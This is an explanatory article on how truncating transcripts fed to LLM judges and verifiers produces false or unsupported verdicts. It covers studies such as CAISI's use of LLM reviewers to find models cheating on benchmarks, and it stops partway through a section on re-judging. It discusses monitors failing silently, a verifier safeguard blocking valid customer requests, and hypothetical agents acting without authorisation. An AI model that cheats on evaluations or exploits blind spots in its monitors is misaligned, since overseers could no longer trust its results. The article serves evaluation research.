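# False positives caused by truncated input in LLM-based evaluation, and how to detect them

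## How a conversation reaches an LLM judge and where it is cut

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM that reads a record of behaviour, usually another model's, and returns a verdict. This record, called the transcript, contains every message in the conversation. If the model being judged is an agent (a model that acts through software tools), the transcript also contains every tool call and its result.

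Evaluation software often shortens long transcripts before the judge reads them, which is called input truncation. The judge can then report a violation or a success that the missing text would have overturned. Nobody looking at the results will notice, because a verdict on a third of a transcript has the same form as a verdict on all of it.

### Why evaluators use judges, and what a judge reads

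Some tasks can be graded without an LLM judge. If an agent has to change a flight booking, code can compare the final database with the intended result. This requires an answer key, which a company running an agent for real customers doesn't have, as Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Instead, the company has an LLM read the transcript and return pass or fail.

The other reason for using LLM judges is volume. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, wanted to find cases where models had cheated on its benchmarks. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) explains that CAISI had too many models and benchmarks to read every transcript by hand, so it used LLM reviewers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) adds that judges are cheaper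 and faster than human graders. It also reports that strong judges have matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, though agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise.

A judge's only information about a run is what its prompt contains. CAISI's prompt contains a rubric, the formatted transcript and background on the task, such as the original score and the intended solution. The rubric lists the kinds of cheating to look for, with examples of what to include and exclude. The transcript includes the system and user messages, the model's messages, its tool calls and the tool responses. The judge returns a score for each category that applies, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then combines the scores of several judges.

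*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) includes the full text of a judge prompt. The benchmark tests whether an agent working inside a company checks that a request is permitted before carrying it out. The prompt begins with instructions, a summary of the case and a description of the risk. It then lists facts that code has already computed from the tool log, such as whether the agent took a harmful action, which the judge may not contradict. The transcript follows between random tags, with a warning to treat everything inside them as evidence and not to follow any instructions in it. The prompt ends with five questions, including whether the agent explicitly pointed out the specific risk and whether it declined the request.

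This judge made 13,519 calls for 13,490 runs and read an average of 4,246 tokens per run. A token is the unit in which models process text. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives its length as roughly four characters of English, so the average input was about 17,000 characters.

### Positives, false positives and unsupported positives

A positive is a verdict that the property the judge was asked to look for is present, whether that property is good or bad. For CAISI's reviewers, a positive is detected cheating. For Im's judge, it can be a pass, meaning that the agent handled the customer correctly. In DeputyBench, each question has its own positive, and "true" on the first question means that the agent spoke up about the risk. Any claim about false positives therefore has to name the property.

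A false positive is a positive verdict that is not true of the whole transcript. Im describes an example in which the judge was assessing success. A customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

An unsupported positive is a positive verdict that the text given to the judge is not enough to settle, whether or not the verdict is true. Suppose a judge reads only the first half of a run, in which an agent says it will delete some customer records, and returns "violation". In the second half, the agent may have deleted the records, or it may have asked for permission and stopped when it got none. The verdict is true if the agent deleted the records and false if it stopped, but it is unsupported either way because the judge's input left out the second half. An evaluator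 who checks only whether verdicts are correct will miss the unsupported positives that happen to be true.

The cut point is the position at which text stops being visible to the judge, and the decisive passage is the part of the transcript that determines the correct verdict. Truncation harms the evaluation when it removes the decisive passage, so losing one sentence can do more harm than losing 90% of a transcript.

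### Where text goes missing

Text can first be lost when the program that runs the evaluation saves messages to a log file. To keep the file small, the program may save only the beginning of each message. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of a benchmark on Indian financial regulation, discloses log caps of 200, 300 or 500 characters, depending on the script, and a further cap that used to apply to the judge's input. Export tools can also truncate text. In *Why are dataset logs truncated?*, a post on Google's developer forum, urukalo reported that exported prompts and responses were trimmed to roughly 205 to 230 characters, although the log page showed them complete. If no other copy exists, the missing text can't be recovered, even by using a judge that accepts longer input.

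Some judges read a short summary compiled by a script instead of the transcript. The judge in *Our Own Jev* (2026), which classifies coding sessions, reads a summary containing the first 200 characters of the opening request, the number of turns, tool calls and errors, the tools and file types involved, and whether a test run or a build took place. The larger model that supplied its training labels read the same summary, so the two can agree on every session even though neither has read anything the assistant wrote.

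**Caps on each message or tool result.** Tool results are an obvious place to cut, because a single one can hold an entire file or database listing. DeputyBench gives each message or tool call one line in the judge's transcript and cuts tool results at 1,500 characters. The judge still sees the order of events and everything the agent wrote, but it loses the end of every long document the agent consulted, and its instructions do not mention the limit. The cuts do not affect DeputyBench's main findings, because Zhao and Lin compute safety and task completion from audit records, without the judge. They could affect a secondary label for whether the agent noticed the risk, which the judge assigns and no person checked.

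When a conversation is too long, software for chat applications usually keeps the most recent messages. *trim messages*, a documentation page for the widely used toolkit LangChain, describes a "last" strategy that keeps the final messages up to a token limit. *Build the Chat Prompt*, from the documentation of a smaller library called kani, describes a default that keeps the system prompt and any messages the developer has pinned, then as many of the most recent messages as fit. This suits a chatbot, which has to answer the latest question. But an evaluator who reuses the same function for a judge cuts off the beginning of a long transcript, where the user has often given permission or set the rules.

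**Keeping the head, the tail or both.** A script can also treat the whole transcript as one string and cut it to length. The simplest head-only rule is in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, where it applies to the documents the tested models read. The evaluators cut the end off any document that is too long. They never cut the instructions, and they reserve part of the model's context window for its answer, so the document has less room than the advertised window size.

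*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) applies a head-only rule to the input of its judges. YouRA is a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes it up, and each of its four judges receives the task description, the paper, the code, the result files and the experimental logs. When a request exceeded a judge's limit, Woo and colleagues kept the task description and the paper whole and trimmed the combined code, results and logs from the end, repeating this until the request fitted. But the rubric's soundness score covers whether the data support the claims, whether the code is consistent and whether the reported results are real, and the evidence for all three is in the material they trimmed. The four judges come from different companies and have different limits, so they may also have read different amounts of the same submission. Woo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations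 that the trimming may disadvantage papers with extensive code, results or logs.

A judge can keep both ends of a conversation and drop the middle. Im's judge does this above 12,000 characters, marks the cut with "[trimmed]", and separately limits each tool result to 600 characters.

**Overflow of the context window.** The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at one time. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* puts the range for current models at 32,000 tokens to a claimed several million. It warns that when the input is longer than the window, the earlier portions drop out, and that people using a chat interface may not know this has happened. If the rubric is at the top of a judge's prompt, software that discards text from the top removes the rubric first.

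The context window in use is often much smaller than the one the model supports. In Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware, the default depends on the graphics card's memory. According to Ollama's *Context length*, it is 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 between 24 and 48 GiB, and 256,000 from 48 GiB upwards. Ollama's FAQ instead gives a single default of 4,096 tokens, which agrees with the first page only for small cards, so anyone who relies on the default should check the running value with `ollama ps`. A Stanford guide to its computing cluster adds that the limit applies even when the model supports more, and that many of the models in question could take 128,000 tokens. The average DeputyBench judge prompt, at 4,246 tokens, would not have fitted within a limit of 4,096.

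Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026), in *Stan*, ran into this Ollama default when it was lower, at 2,048 tokens. They built an assistant for a university thermodynamics course and used a local model to summarise lecture transcripts of about 13,000 tokens. The model received about 15% of each transcript, and no error appeared. A judge on the same server would have lost the same share of an input that long.

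### Which cuts leave a trace

The best outcome is for the server to reject a prompt that exceeds the context window. llama.cpp, another server for local models, does this with an HTTP 400 error, which stops the evaluation until somebody deals with it. The llama.cpp change log *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* records that in streaming mode the server used to send the success code and put the error message in the reply, so a script that checked only the code would have continued.

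Ollama's truncation is harder to spot. In the source code for version 0.5.13, Ollama drops messages until the rest fit, but always keeps the system messages and the latest message. The forum thread *OLLAMA and max_tokens etc* quotes a December 2024 server warning that a prompt of 2,527 tokens was shortened to 2,048. The warning is in the server's log file, so neither the judge nor an evaluator who reads only verdicts sees it.

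Hosted services can truncate input in even subtler ways. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* explains that the company's chat service, with its automatic setting on, splits the supplied documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the text fits. If the text still doesn't fit, the service returns an error. Because the ranking determines which chunks are dropped, there is no single cut point, and gaps can appear anywhere in the documents.

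A marker such as "[trimmed]" at least indicates that text is missing. Without one, a cut in the middle of a word is still a clue, but a cut between two messages leaves a well-formed conversation that starts a little late or ends a little early, with no sign that anything was removed. A shortened tool result gives a weaker clue than a broken word. It may end oddly, but many complete tool results also look odd, and the agent's next message shows no sign of the cut.

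### Three rules applied to one transcript

Suppose an employee asks an agent to mail the March customer list to an outside auditor. The agent looks up the company's export policy, which begins with a general ban on sending customer data outside the company and, 5,200 characters in, makes an exception for this auditor. The agent then fetches the list, sends it and reports back. The transcript is 20,000 characters long, about 5,000 tokens. The judge has to decide whether the agent broke the policy, and the correct answer is no. The table lists what the judge would see under three rules for truncating the transcript.

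| Part of the transcript | Length | Keep the first 8,000 characters | Keep the last 8,000 characters | Cap tool results at 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | 1,000 | whole | gone | whole |
| Tool result: export policy | 6,000 | whole, with the exception | gone | ban only, exception gone |
| Agent's plan | 1,000 | whole | gone | whole |
| Tool result: customer list | 6,000 | gone | last 2,000 | first 1,500 |
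| Agent's call that sends the mail | 1,000 | gone | whole | whole |
| Tool result: mail server's report | 3,000 | gone | whole | first 1,500 |
| Agent's closing message | 2,000 | gone | whole | whole |
| Text shown to the judge | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 9,500 |

The head-only rule keeps the exception but cuts the agent's action, so the text doesn't show whether the agent sent anything. Under the tail-only rule, the judge sees the action without the policy, the request or the reason for both. The cap on tool results shows the most text and looks the most complete, since all seven parts are there in order, but the judge sees a ban on exports followed by an export. Keeping 4,000 characters at each end would be no better, because the exception and the call that sent the mail both fall in the gap.

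### Why the cuts persist

Simon Willison recorded in 2025 that the context window of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had grown from 200,000 tokens to one million, and that Google and OpenAI already had models with windows that large. Cost is a poor reason to shorten transcripts the size of the invented one above. Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, so reading that transcript in full would cost a cent and a half. At the same rate, all the text that the DeputyBench judge read, some 57 million tokens, would cost about $172.

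Cost becomes a stronger reason to truncate as agents run longer. At $3 per million input tokens, sending a 150,000-token transcript to a judge costs 45 cents. Sending 10,000 of them costs $4,500, or $13,500 with a panel of three judges, and the cost recurs for every new model tested. Capping the length of tool results can remove most of this cost with one line of code.

When evaluators run judges on their own machines, a longer context takes more memory, according to Ollama's documentation. Ollama therefore defaults to 4,000 tokens on graphics cards with little memory, although the documentation recommends at least 64,000 for agents and similar work.

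When a panel of judges evaluates the same record, the record has to fit within every judge's limits. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares six LLM judges on agents' tool calls. Its longest records came close to the limits of some judges, particularly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the judges' replies were cut off or malformed. About 10,500 combinations of record and judge (3.3%) still had no verdict after two retries, and the benchmark excluded them. A missing verdict is at least easy to notice, unlike a verdict based on half a transcript. But excluding records because they are long changes which records the average describes.

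*LLMs in Qualitative Research* notes, from earlier work in computer science, that models can do worse as the input grows, even when all of it fits in the context window. An evaluator might therefore shorten a transcript in the hope of a more careful reading. This reasoning supports selecting text by relevance, but not cutting it at character 1,500 regardless of what comes next.

### When the evaluated model's own answer stops short

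A transcript can also reach the judge incomplete because the evaluated model never finished its answer. Developers limit how many tokens a model may generate, and the answer stops at that limit, even in mid-sentence, which is called output truncation. A second grading can include text lost to input truncation if it was kept, but it can't restore text lost to output truncation because the model never generated it.

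An answer that breaks off after 500 characters looks the same to the judge whether the model ran out of tokens, the logging code saved only 500 characters, or the judge's own script trimmed the text. Settings and truncation flags can distinguish these cases, but they are rarely in the prompt. The obvious reading is that the model failed to finish, so the judge may fault the model for a cut that the evaluator made.

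Tight output limits can cut off most of the answers in a dataset. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) studied how to send each question to the cheapest model that can answer it, using an LLM judge to score 206,756 answers from four models of different sizes. A 256-token limit cut off 65% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and a 512-token limit cut off 57% on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. The judge scored answers from 0 to 2 and typically gave unfinished ones 0 or 1, even when the model had already identified the right option.

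A simple program searched each MMLU answer for the chosen letter and failed to find one in 5.4% to 12.4% of cases, depending on the model. Since 65% of answers were unfinished, most of the unfinished ones must still have contained a letter. The largest model chose the correct letter on 82.1% of the questions, but the judge gave it full marks on only 58.3%.

Truncation accounts for only part of that gap. Garg and Sagtani attribute much of it to the judge rewarding complete and well-presented reasoning, but that effect is hard to separate from truncation when most of the answers were incomplete. On MedQA, though, the judge scored the two larger models higher than the letter count did, despite the 57%. The figures show that generation limits stopped most answers on both tests, but it is less clear how many points each cut took away. Garg and Sagtani recommend limits that stop fewer than 5% of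 answers.

If the property being measured is success, an unfair 0 is a missed positive. Garg and Sagtani also counted questions that none of the four models could solve, and for that property the same 0 makes a false positive more likely. The judge's scores classified 20.5% of MMLU questions as unsolvable, compared with about 17.9% when answers were scored by the letters the models chose.

A higher token limit helps in some cases and not in others. In *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark on time-related reasoning in law, a small model with its reasoning mode on ran out of tokens before giving a valid answer in 41 of 180 cases. Each counted as zero, which lowered its accuracy from 74.10% on the finished answers to 57.22% overall. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) doubled the limit on questions about accounting and audit law from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, and accuracy changed by 0.21%,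 well inside the margin of error. With the larger limit, the model gained 130 correct answers and lost 103 others. In most of the answers that hit the limit, the model was going back and forth between readings of a statute without settling on one.

DeShong and colleagues have looked most closely at how judges treat unfinished answers. They fine-tuned two small models to coach dental hygiene students, limited their answers to 1,536 tokens, and had five judges score the results. Thirty-five answers hit the limit, all from two versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. The table compares them with the 365 answers from those versions that ended normally. The first three columns are scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and the last is the share of answers that the judge flagged as containing invented claims.

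| Judge | Instruction following (complete → cut) | Relevance (complete → cut) | Completeness (complete → cut) | Flagged for hallucination (complete → cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.955 → 0.271 | 0.981 → 0.436 | 0.846 → 0.829 | 0.181 → 0.514 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.991 → 0.714 | 0.988 → 0.479 | 0.781 → 0.807 | 0.323 → 0.486 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.992 → 0.629 | 0.998 → 0.629 | 0.939 → 0.892 | 0.146 → 0.229 |
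| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.816 → 0.636 | 0.990 → 0.607 | 0.854 → 0.800 | 0.203 → 0.229 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.864 → 0.693 | 0.992 → 0.979 | 0.947 → 0.914 | 0.044 → 0.057 |

All five judges scored the unfinished answers lower on instruction following, with drops ranging from 0.171 for Granite-4.2-30B to 0.684 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Granite-4.2-30B's relevance scores barely changed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the unfinished answers slightly higher on completeness than the finished ones, which DeShong and colleagues call a change in the wrong direction.

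Nearly all of the unfinished answers in the table had already given their feedback and then run on into repeated, unrelated or fabricated text until the limit stopped them. The judges were reacting at least partly to that text, and rightly so. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged half of the unfinished answers for hallucination, and many of those were probably true positives. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. With 35 answers from a single model and no expert grades to compare against, the study cannot separate the penalty for the missing ending from the penalty for the rambling before it.

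## How missing text produces a false positive

Truncation is more likely to falsify a verdict that an agent failed to do something than a verdict that it did something. A single missing line can make it false that the agent never asked for permission. But if the verdict is that the agent emailed a customer list, and the email is in the part the judge received, the rest of the transcript will rarely change that.

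### When the visible text settles a verdict

In the earlier example of an agent that planned to delete customer records, the judge's input was the same whether the agent went on to delete them or stopped. A judge that must choose between "violation" and "no violation" cannot reliably be right in both cases, however capable it is.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for software that monitors groups of machines, such as a robot swarm. If an adversary can block the machines' reports, no monitor can always give a definite answer, always meet its deadline and never be wrong. A monitor that has to be both right and on time needs a third answer, "unknown", which a judge that returns only pass or fail doesn't have.

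An evaluator can test whether a single positive is unsupported by trying to think of a plausible missing passage that would fit the visible text and make the verdict false. Whether such a passage can be found depends mostly on the kind of claim the judge makes.

### Four kinds of claim

A claim that X occurred is the safest kind to judge from a truncated transcript. It is what Kekatos and colleagues call a "monotone-witness" property, meaning that a finite set of events can prove it and no further events can undo the proof. If the messages that prove the claim are in the part the judge reads, they are also in the whole transcript, so truncation can cause the judge to miss an occurrence but not to report a false one.

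Conversations are harder to judge from an excerpt than machine reports are, because the meaning of a sentence depends on the surrounding text. A threatening letter written by a model can look harmful if the missing first message asked for a letter from the villain of a novel. An agent's deletion of a folder can look unauthorized if the user's instruction to delete it is missing. Missing later text can have the same effect, for example if the user goes on to reveal that an apparent emergency was a drill. The visible passage also has to support the specific finding. An agent's message that it has sent a refund proves only that the agent reported one. The proof of the refund is in the tool result, which a length cap may have shortened.

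Many rubrics count an act as a violation only if the user didn't authorise it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) is about agents that do more than the user asked. Its judge must not count an act that the user authorised beforehand or at the time, and a message saying only "just publish it" is enough authorisation. For each change the agent makes, the judge has to name the instruction that covers it or state that none does. If the judge flags an agent for publishing a package, it is therefore claiming both that the agent published it and that nobody had told it to. The publishing command is enough to prove the first claim, but the judge needs the whole conversation up to that command to establish the second.

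Claims that X never occurred are the most vulnerable to truncation, because X could be in any passage the judge didn't read. Rubrics often contain such claims without the word "never". "Failed to warn", "without consent", "ignored the policy" and "unprompted" all depend on something being absent. An evaluator who assumes that positives are safe from truncation because the judge must have found something will miss these cases.

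*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states that failing to find something supports a "no" only if the evidence is complete for everything the question covers. For example, a full index of titles from every track can show that no paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, but the top 20 search results can't, and neither can a complete index of only the main track.

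By the same condition, missing text is harmless if it falls outside the scope of the claim. Verifying "The agent did not check the customer's identity before the refund" requires everything before the refund and nothing after it. "The agent never apologised" can still be verified when tool results are capped, because an apology would be in the agent's own messages. But if even one message within the claim's scope is missing, the claim is unsupported.

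Whether a claim of the form "it ended in X" is true depends on the last event that affected X. Runtime verification, which checks a program's events while it runs, deals with a similar problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, covers a system called TemporalGuard that treats an LLM conversation as such a run. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses four verdicts for an unfinished run: true, currently true, currently false and false. "True" and "false" apply only when no later event could change the answer.

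A judge that reads only the beginning of a transcript is like such a monitor. It can call "X occurred" "true" as soon as X appears, but it can call "X never occurred" at most "currently true", since X may come in the next message. Its verdict on "It ended in X" will usually switch between "currently true" and "currently false" as the transcript continues. A judge that can answer only yes or no will tend to report "currently true" as "yes", which is a false positive if later text makes the claim false.

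The beginning of a transcript sometimes determines how it ends. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a mathematical treatment of runtime verification, calls such beginnings definitive prefixes. For example, if an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, the conversation can't end with the file intact. For claims about how a transcript ends, keeping only the end is usually better than keeping only the beginning, but it is not always enough. If the agent locks an account in its second message and then talks about something else for an hour, the last few messages may not show that the account is still locked.

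Whether a judge has enough evidence for a verdict of "mostly X" depends on how much of the transcript it reads. If a transcript has *n* messages and the judge reads only some of them, finding X in *x*, the guaranteed share is *x/n*, because in the worst case none of the hidden messages shows X. "Mostly" means more than half, so the positive is supported only if *x* is greater than *n*/2.

If the judge reads three quarters of a conversation's messages, more than two thirds of those must show X to support a verdict that the conversation mostly shows X. If it reads half or less, what it reads cannot support that verdict, even if every visible message shows X. The longest conversation in Im's human-labelled sample ran to 26,195 characters, and Im's judge read at most about 12,000, so it could not have supported a "mostly" verdict about that conversation.

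A random sample of messages would allow an estimate, but the beginning and end of a conversation are not representative, because people state their problem at the start and say thank you at the end. According to *SoK*, simple temporal logic can express rules about events and their order but cannot add up numbers, so a rate over a window needs a different formalism.

To claim that a conversation "drifted towards X", a judge has to compare early text with late text, so the claim is unsupported if either is missing. If only the middle is missing, the judge can establish that the conversation changed, but not whether it changed gradually or in a single message.

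The table applies these results to the cutting rules from the previous section. For the cap on tool results, it assumes the judge still sees every message the agent wrote.

| Claim | Keep the beginning | Keep the end | Keep both ends | Cap tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X occurred", with X in view | supported, unless later text changes its meaning | supported, unless earlier permission or framing changes its meaning | supported, unless the gap changes its meaning | supported for the agent's words; for effects, only if the proof is within the cap |
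| "X never occurred" | unsupported, unless the claim concerns only the visible part | unsupported, with the same exception | unsupported, with the same exception | supported for the agent's words, unsupported for the contents of tool results |
| "It ended in X" | unsupported, unless X is irreversible | supported if the end shows the final state | supported if the end shows the final state | supported unless the final state is in a shortened result |
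| "Mostly X" | supported only if visible X exceeds half of the whole | same | same | supported for the agent's messages |
| "Drifted towards X" | unsupported | unsupported | supports a change, not a gradual one | supported for the agent's messages |

A verdict such as "the agent handled this request correctly" combines several of these claims: that the agent did what the customer needed, did nothing forbidden along the way and left things in the right state. Almost any truncation leaves such a positive verdict unsupported.

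### One conversation under three cuts

Suppose a phone company's customer wants a cheaper plan and exchanges ten messages with an agent. The customer gives an account PIN (message 1). The agent verifies it and asks how much data the customer uses (2), and the customer answers (3). The agent recommends the Basic plan and quotes £12 a month (4), although the price list says £15. The customer asks whether leaving the current plan early costs anything (5). The agent says there is a £20 fee and asks whether to go ahead (6). The customer accepts the fee and agrees to switch (7), and the agent switches the plan and charges the fee (8). The customer then asks whether the first bill will be £12 (9). The agent apologises, corrects the price to £15 and offers to switch the customer back (10).

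The judge has the price list and can read six messages of the transcript. It answers four yes-or-no questions about the agent's conduct, and each "yes" counts as a positive, meaning the judge found a fault. The correct answer to all four, based on the full transcript, is no.

| Question | Messages 1–6 | Messages 5–10 | Messages 1–3 and 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent charge a fee the customer had not agreed to? | no | no | **yes** |
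| Did the agent change the account without checking identity? | no | **yes** | no |
| Did the conversation end with the customer misinformed about the price? | **yes** | no | no |
| Did most of the agent's messages mention a fee? | no | **yes** | no |

The head-only cut ends with a wrong price and no correction, which could lead the judge to conclude that the agent misinformed the customer. The tail-only cut starts after the PIN check, so the agent appears to change an account without verifying the customer's identity. Two of the three agent messages in this cut mention the fee, compared with two of five in the whole conversation.

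Keeping both ends of the conversation preserves the PIN check and the correction but cuts the customer's agreement to the fee. The judge reads about data use and then sees that the agent has charged £20, with no record that the customer agreed.

Some correct answers are correct by luck. Under the head-only cut, the judge reports no unauthorised charge because its input ends before the charge. If the agent had gone ahead without asking, the judge would have read the same messages, up to the question in message 6, and could still have answered no.

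### Two valid requests that a verifier rejected

Im documents two cases in which a cut like this affected what an agent did. The agents handled customer requests for a simulated shop or airline. Im tested a safeguard in which another model, the verifier, checked each proposed database change for unmet conditions in the company's policy, so a positive result meant the verifier rejected the change.

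The verifier received only a digest of the conversation, which contained the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, the software kept only the last 8 messages.

Twenty messages of just over 300 characters each exceed the 6,000-character limit. If five of the twenty are tool results at the 800-character cap, the other fifteen have only 2,000 characters between them. Exceeding that limit by one character can remove twelve messages at once.

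In one retail conversation, a customer asked for a valid change to an order. The policy required the order to be pending, and it was. The tool result that showed this was 1,304 characters long, and the status began at character 950, so the 800-character cap removed it. The verifier rejected the change five times. From the second rejection on, its reason was that the pending status "is not confirmed by the conversation". The software then blocked the change and ended the conversation.

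In another retail conversation, a customer who had proved their identity near the start wanted to cancel one order and return another. Five long tool results pushed the digest over 6,000 characters, which shrank the window to 8 messages and cut out the identity check. The verifier rejected the requests three times, twice because it found no authentication. The agent gave up and replied without making the changes. The log recorded no block, and the conversation ended as if the agent had completed the work.

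Both rejections rest on a claim that something never occurred. The pending status and the identity check were missing from the verifier's digest, so the verifier wrongly treated them as absent from the conversation. The LLM judge that scored the finished conversations then passed both, although neither customer got what they had validly asked for. Those passes were false positives for success, but Im doesn't attribute them to truncation.

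Across all 2,160 conversations, 59.4% of tool results in the retail setting and 27.5% in the airline setting were longer than 800 characters and so could have caused this error. The missing part of a long result often won't matter, so this doesn't mean the verifier was wrong in 59.4% of retail cases. Im confirmed the mechanism in these two conversations but did not measure how much it affected the totals.

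The totals lean in the direction we would expect from the defect. Among retail conversations with GPT-4.1 as the agent, 17 had the right outcome without safeguards but the wrong one with them, and 4 changed the other way. The outcome here is only whether the agent changed the database when it should have. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.24), and Im did not repair the digest and rerun the experiment.

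The damage also depended on how the software handled a rejection. In a milder setting, it only recorded the rejection and let the change through. In another, it made the agent retry but eventually accepted the last attempt. Only the strictest setting could block a change.

Im later found the same kind of truncation in the packets prepared for the study's human annotators and fixed it before they began. Even careful annotators would have been no more able than the verifier to know about an order status missing from their copy.

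### Why judges answer anyway

A judge that has read too little may give a wrong verdict rather than decline to give one. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took agent runs that seven models had judged correctly and replaced some of the detailed steps with a single summary action. Judges that answered directly then gave the wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in only 0.7%.

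When the judge first had to identify its evidence and decide whether it was sufficient, wrong verdicts fell to 10.6% and missing verdicts rose to 24.0%. The two figures come from partly different sets of runs. They are not false-positive rates because they count errors in both directions, but they do show that a judge usually gives a verdict when asked for one.

A similar experiment removed the evidence altogether. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two judges assessed 300 claims from packets that contained only material written for other claims. Both declined to decide most of the time, but the smaller judge still reached a decision on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. Of these decisions, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the correct label, although the packets did not support them.

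*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a likely explanation, which is that the judge has to rely on its prior expectations when the text lacks the decisive facts and it can't look them up. Those expectations can work well for familiar facts but are less useful for determining whether a particular customer gave the right PIN.

### Why a convincing rationale doesn't help

Reading the judge's explanation can expose a misread message or a misapplied rule, but it is a poor way to detect missing text. The judge writes its explanation from the part it read, so the quotations can be accurate and the reasoning sound even when text is missing. In the phone company example, a judge with messages 5 to 10 could correctly describe the plan switch and the £20 charge, and add that no identity check appears. An evaluator who checked this against the same six messages would agree. The judge's stated confidence is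 also a poor guide because it is based on the same partial text.

Explanations also may not reflect the reasons for a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked judges to compare two summaries, one written by an LLM and the other by an older kind of program. They then changed only the labels on the summaries, using correct labels, swapped labels, and official-looking badges that carried no information. The judges' rankings and explanations shifted substantially with the labels. If an explanation can change while the evidence stays the same, a fluent explanation is weak proof that the evidence was sufficient. The experiment used summaries, so the size of the effect may differ for transcripts.

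A rationale can still help locate the missing text. Im's verifier repeatedly reported that it couldn't find the order status, and a search of the full tool result would have found it 150 characters past the cut.

### When the prompt promises the full transcript

Im's judge prompt, which is separate from the verifier's, states that the judge sees the full transcript. The software sent the same wording even when it had removed the middle of a conversation, so the judge's input could contain both that statement and a "[trimmed]" marker.

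Declaring a record complete can change the correct answer even when the facts in it stay the same. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a software service that must pass its tests and have approval before it goes live. The record shows that it passed but doesn't mention approval. The correct answer to whether the service may go live is "unknown" if the record may be incomplete, but "no" if the prompt declares it complete.

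A judge told that it has the "full transcript" should therefore conclude that anything it can't find there never happened. In the phone company example, the judge can't find an identity check, so it concludes that the agent didn't do one. The mistake is in the prompt, since the judge followed its instructions correctly.

Models differ in how well they follow such declarations. Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models, and accuracy ranged from 69.27% to 99.69% across runs when the prompt declared everything in the record complete. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, almost always switched between "unknown" and "no" when the declaration changed. A good judge should do this, but it leaves the judge with no protection against a false declaration.

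Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found that judges can rely on an incomplete record even when their other evidence suggests otherwise. The judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They had the titles, dates and summaries of both standards and, in some conditions, a line from an official-looking record. For 24 of the replaced standards, Shah and colleagues deleted the replacement from the record, which then listed the old standard as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

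| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The true statement "No replacement recorded" did almost as much damage as the false one. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards still in force, compared with none when it relied on the record.

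These were short records about documents, so the numbers don't transfer directly to conversations. A judge with a shortened transcript may have one added disadvantage, because it often has no second source that could contradict the promise of a full transcript. Im did not test how the "full transcript" wording affected the verdicts. Im kept that wording when re-judging 120 conversations with nothing removed, and few verdicts changed.

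Deleting the word "full" would remove a false statement, but the judge might still treat its input as complete. Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models on pairs of questions with the same facts, where one version of the evidence was complete and the other partial. With prompts that explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got both versions right in 94.9% to 100% of pairs when the text stated whether the evidence was complete, but in only 6.4% to 15.1% when they had to infer this from the type of source. Most of these failures came from treating partial evidence as complete. A transcript cut between two messages, with no marker, gives a judge even less from which to infer whether it is complete.

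## What changes when judges are given the missing text

The most direct way to measure the effect of truncation is re-judging, or grading the same transcripts again with more of their text and everything else unchanged. A verdict that changes between the two gradings is a flip. In the two re-judging experiments below, restoring the text flipped between 4% and 12% of verdicts, in both directions. Studies that withheld nearly all the evidence found much larger effects.

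### Restoring what a cap removed

Im re-judged 120 of the simulated shop and airline conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. Two people had labelled every conversation on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed company policy, and whether it changed the database when, and only when, it should have. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, returned pass or fail, so a positive here is a pass. Im also ran a "policy-aware" judge, the same model with the company's policy in its prompt.

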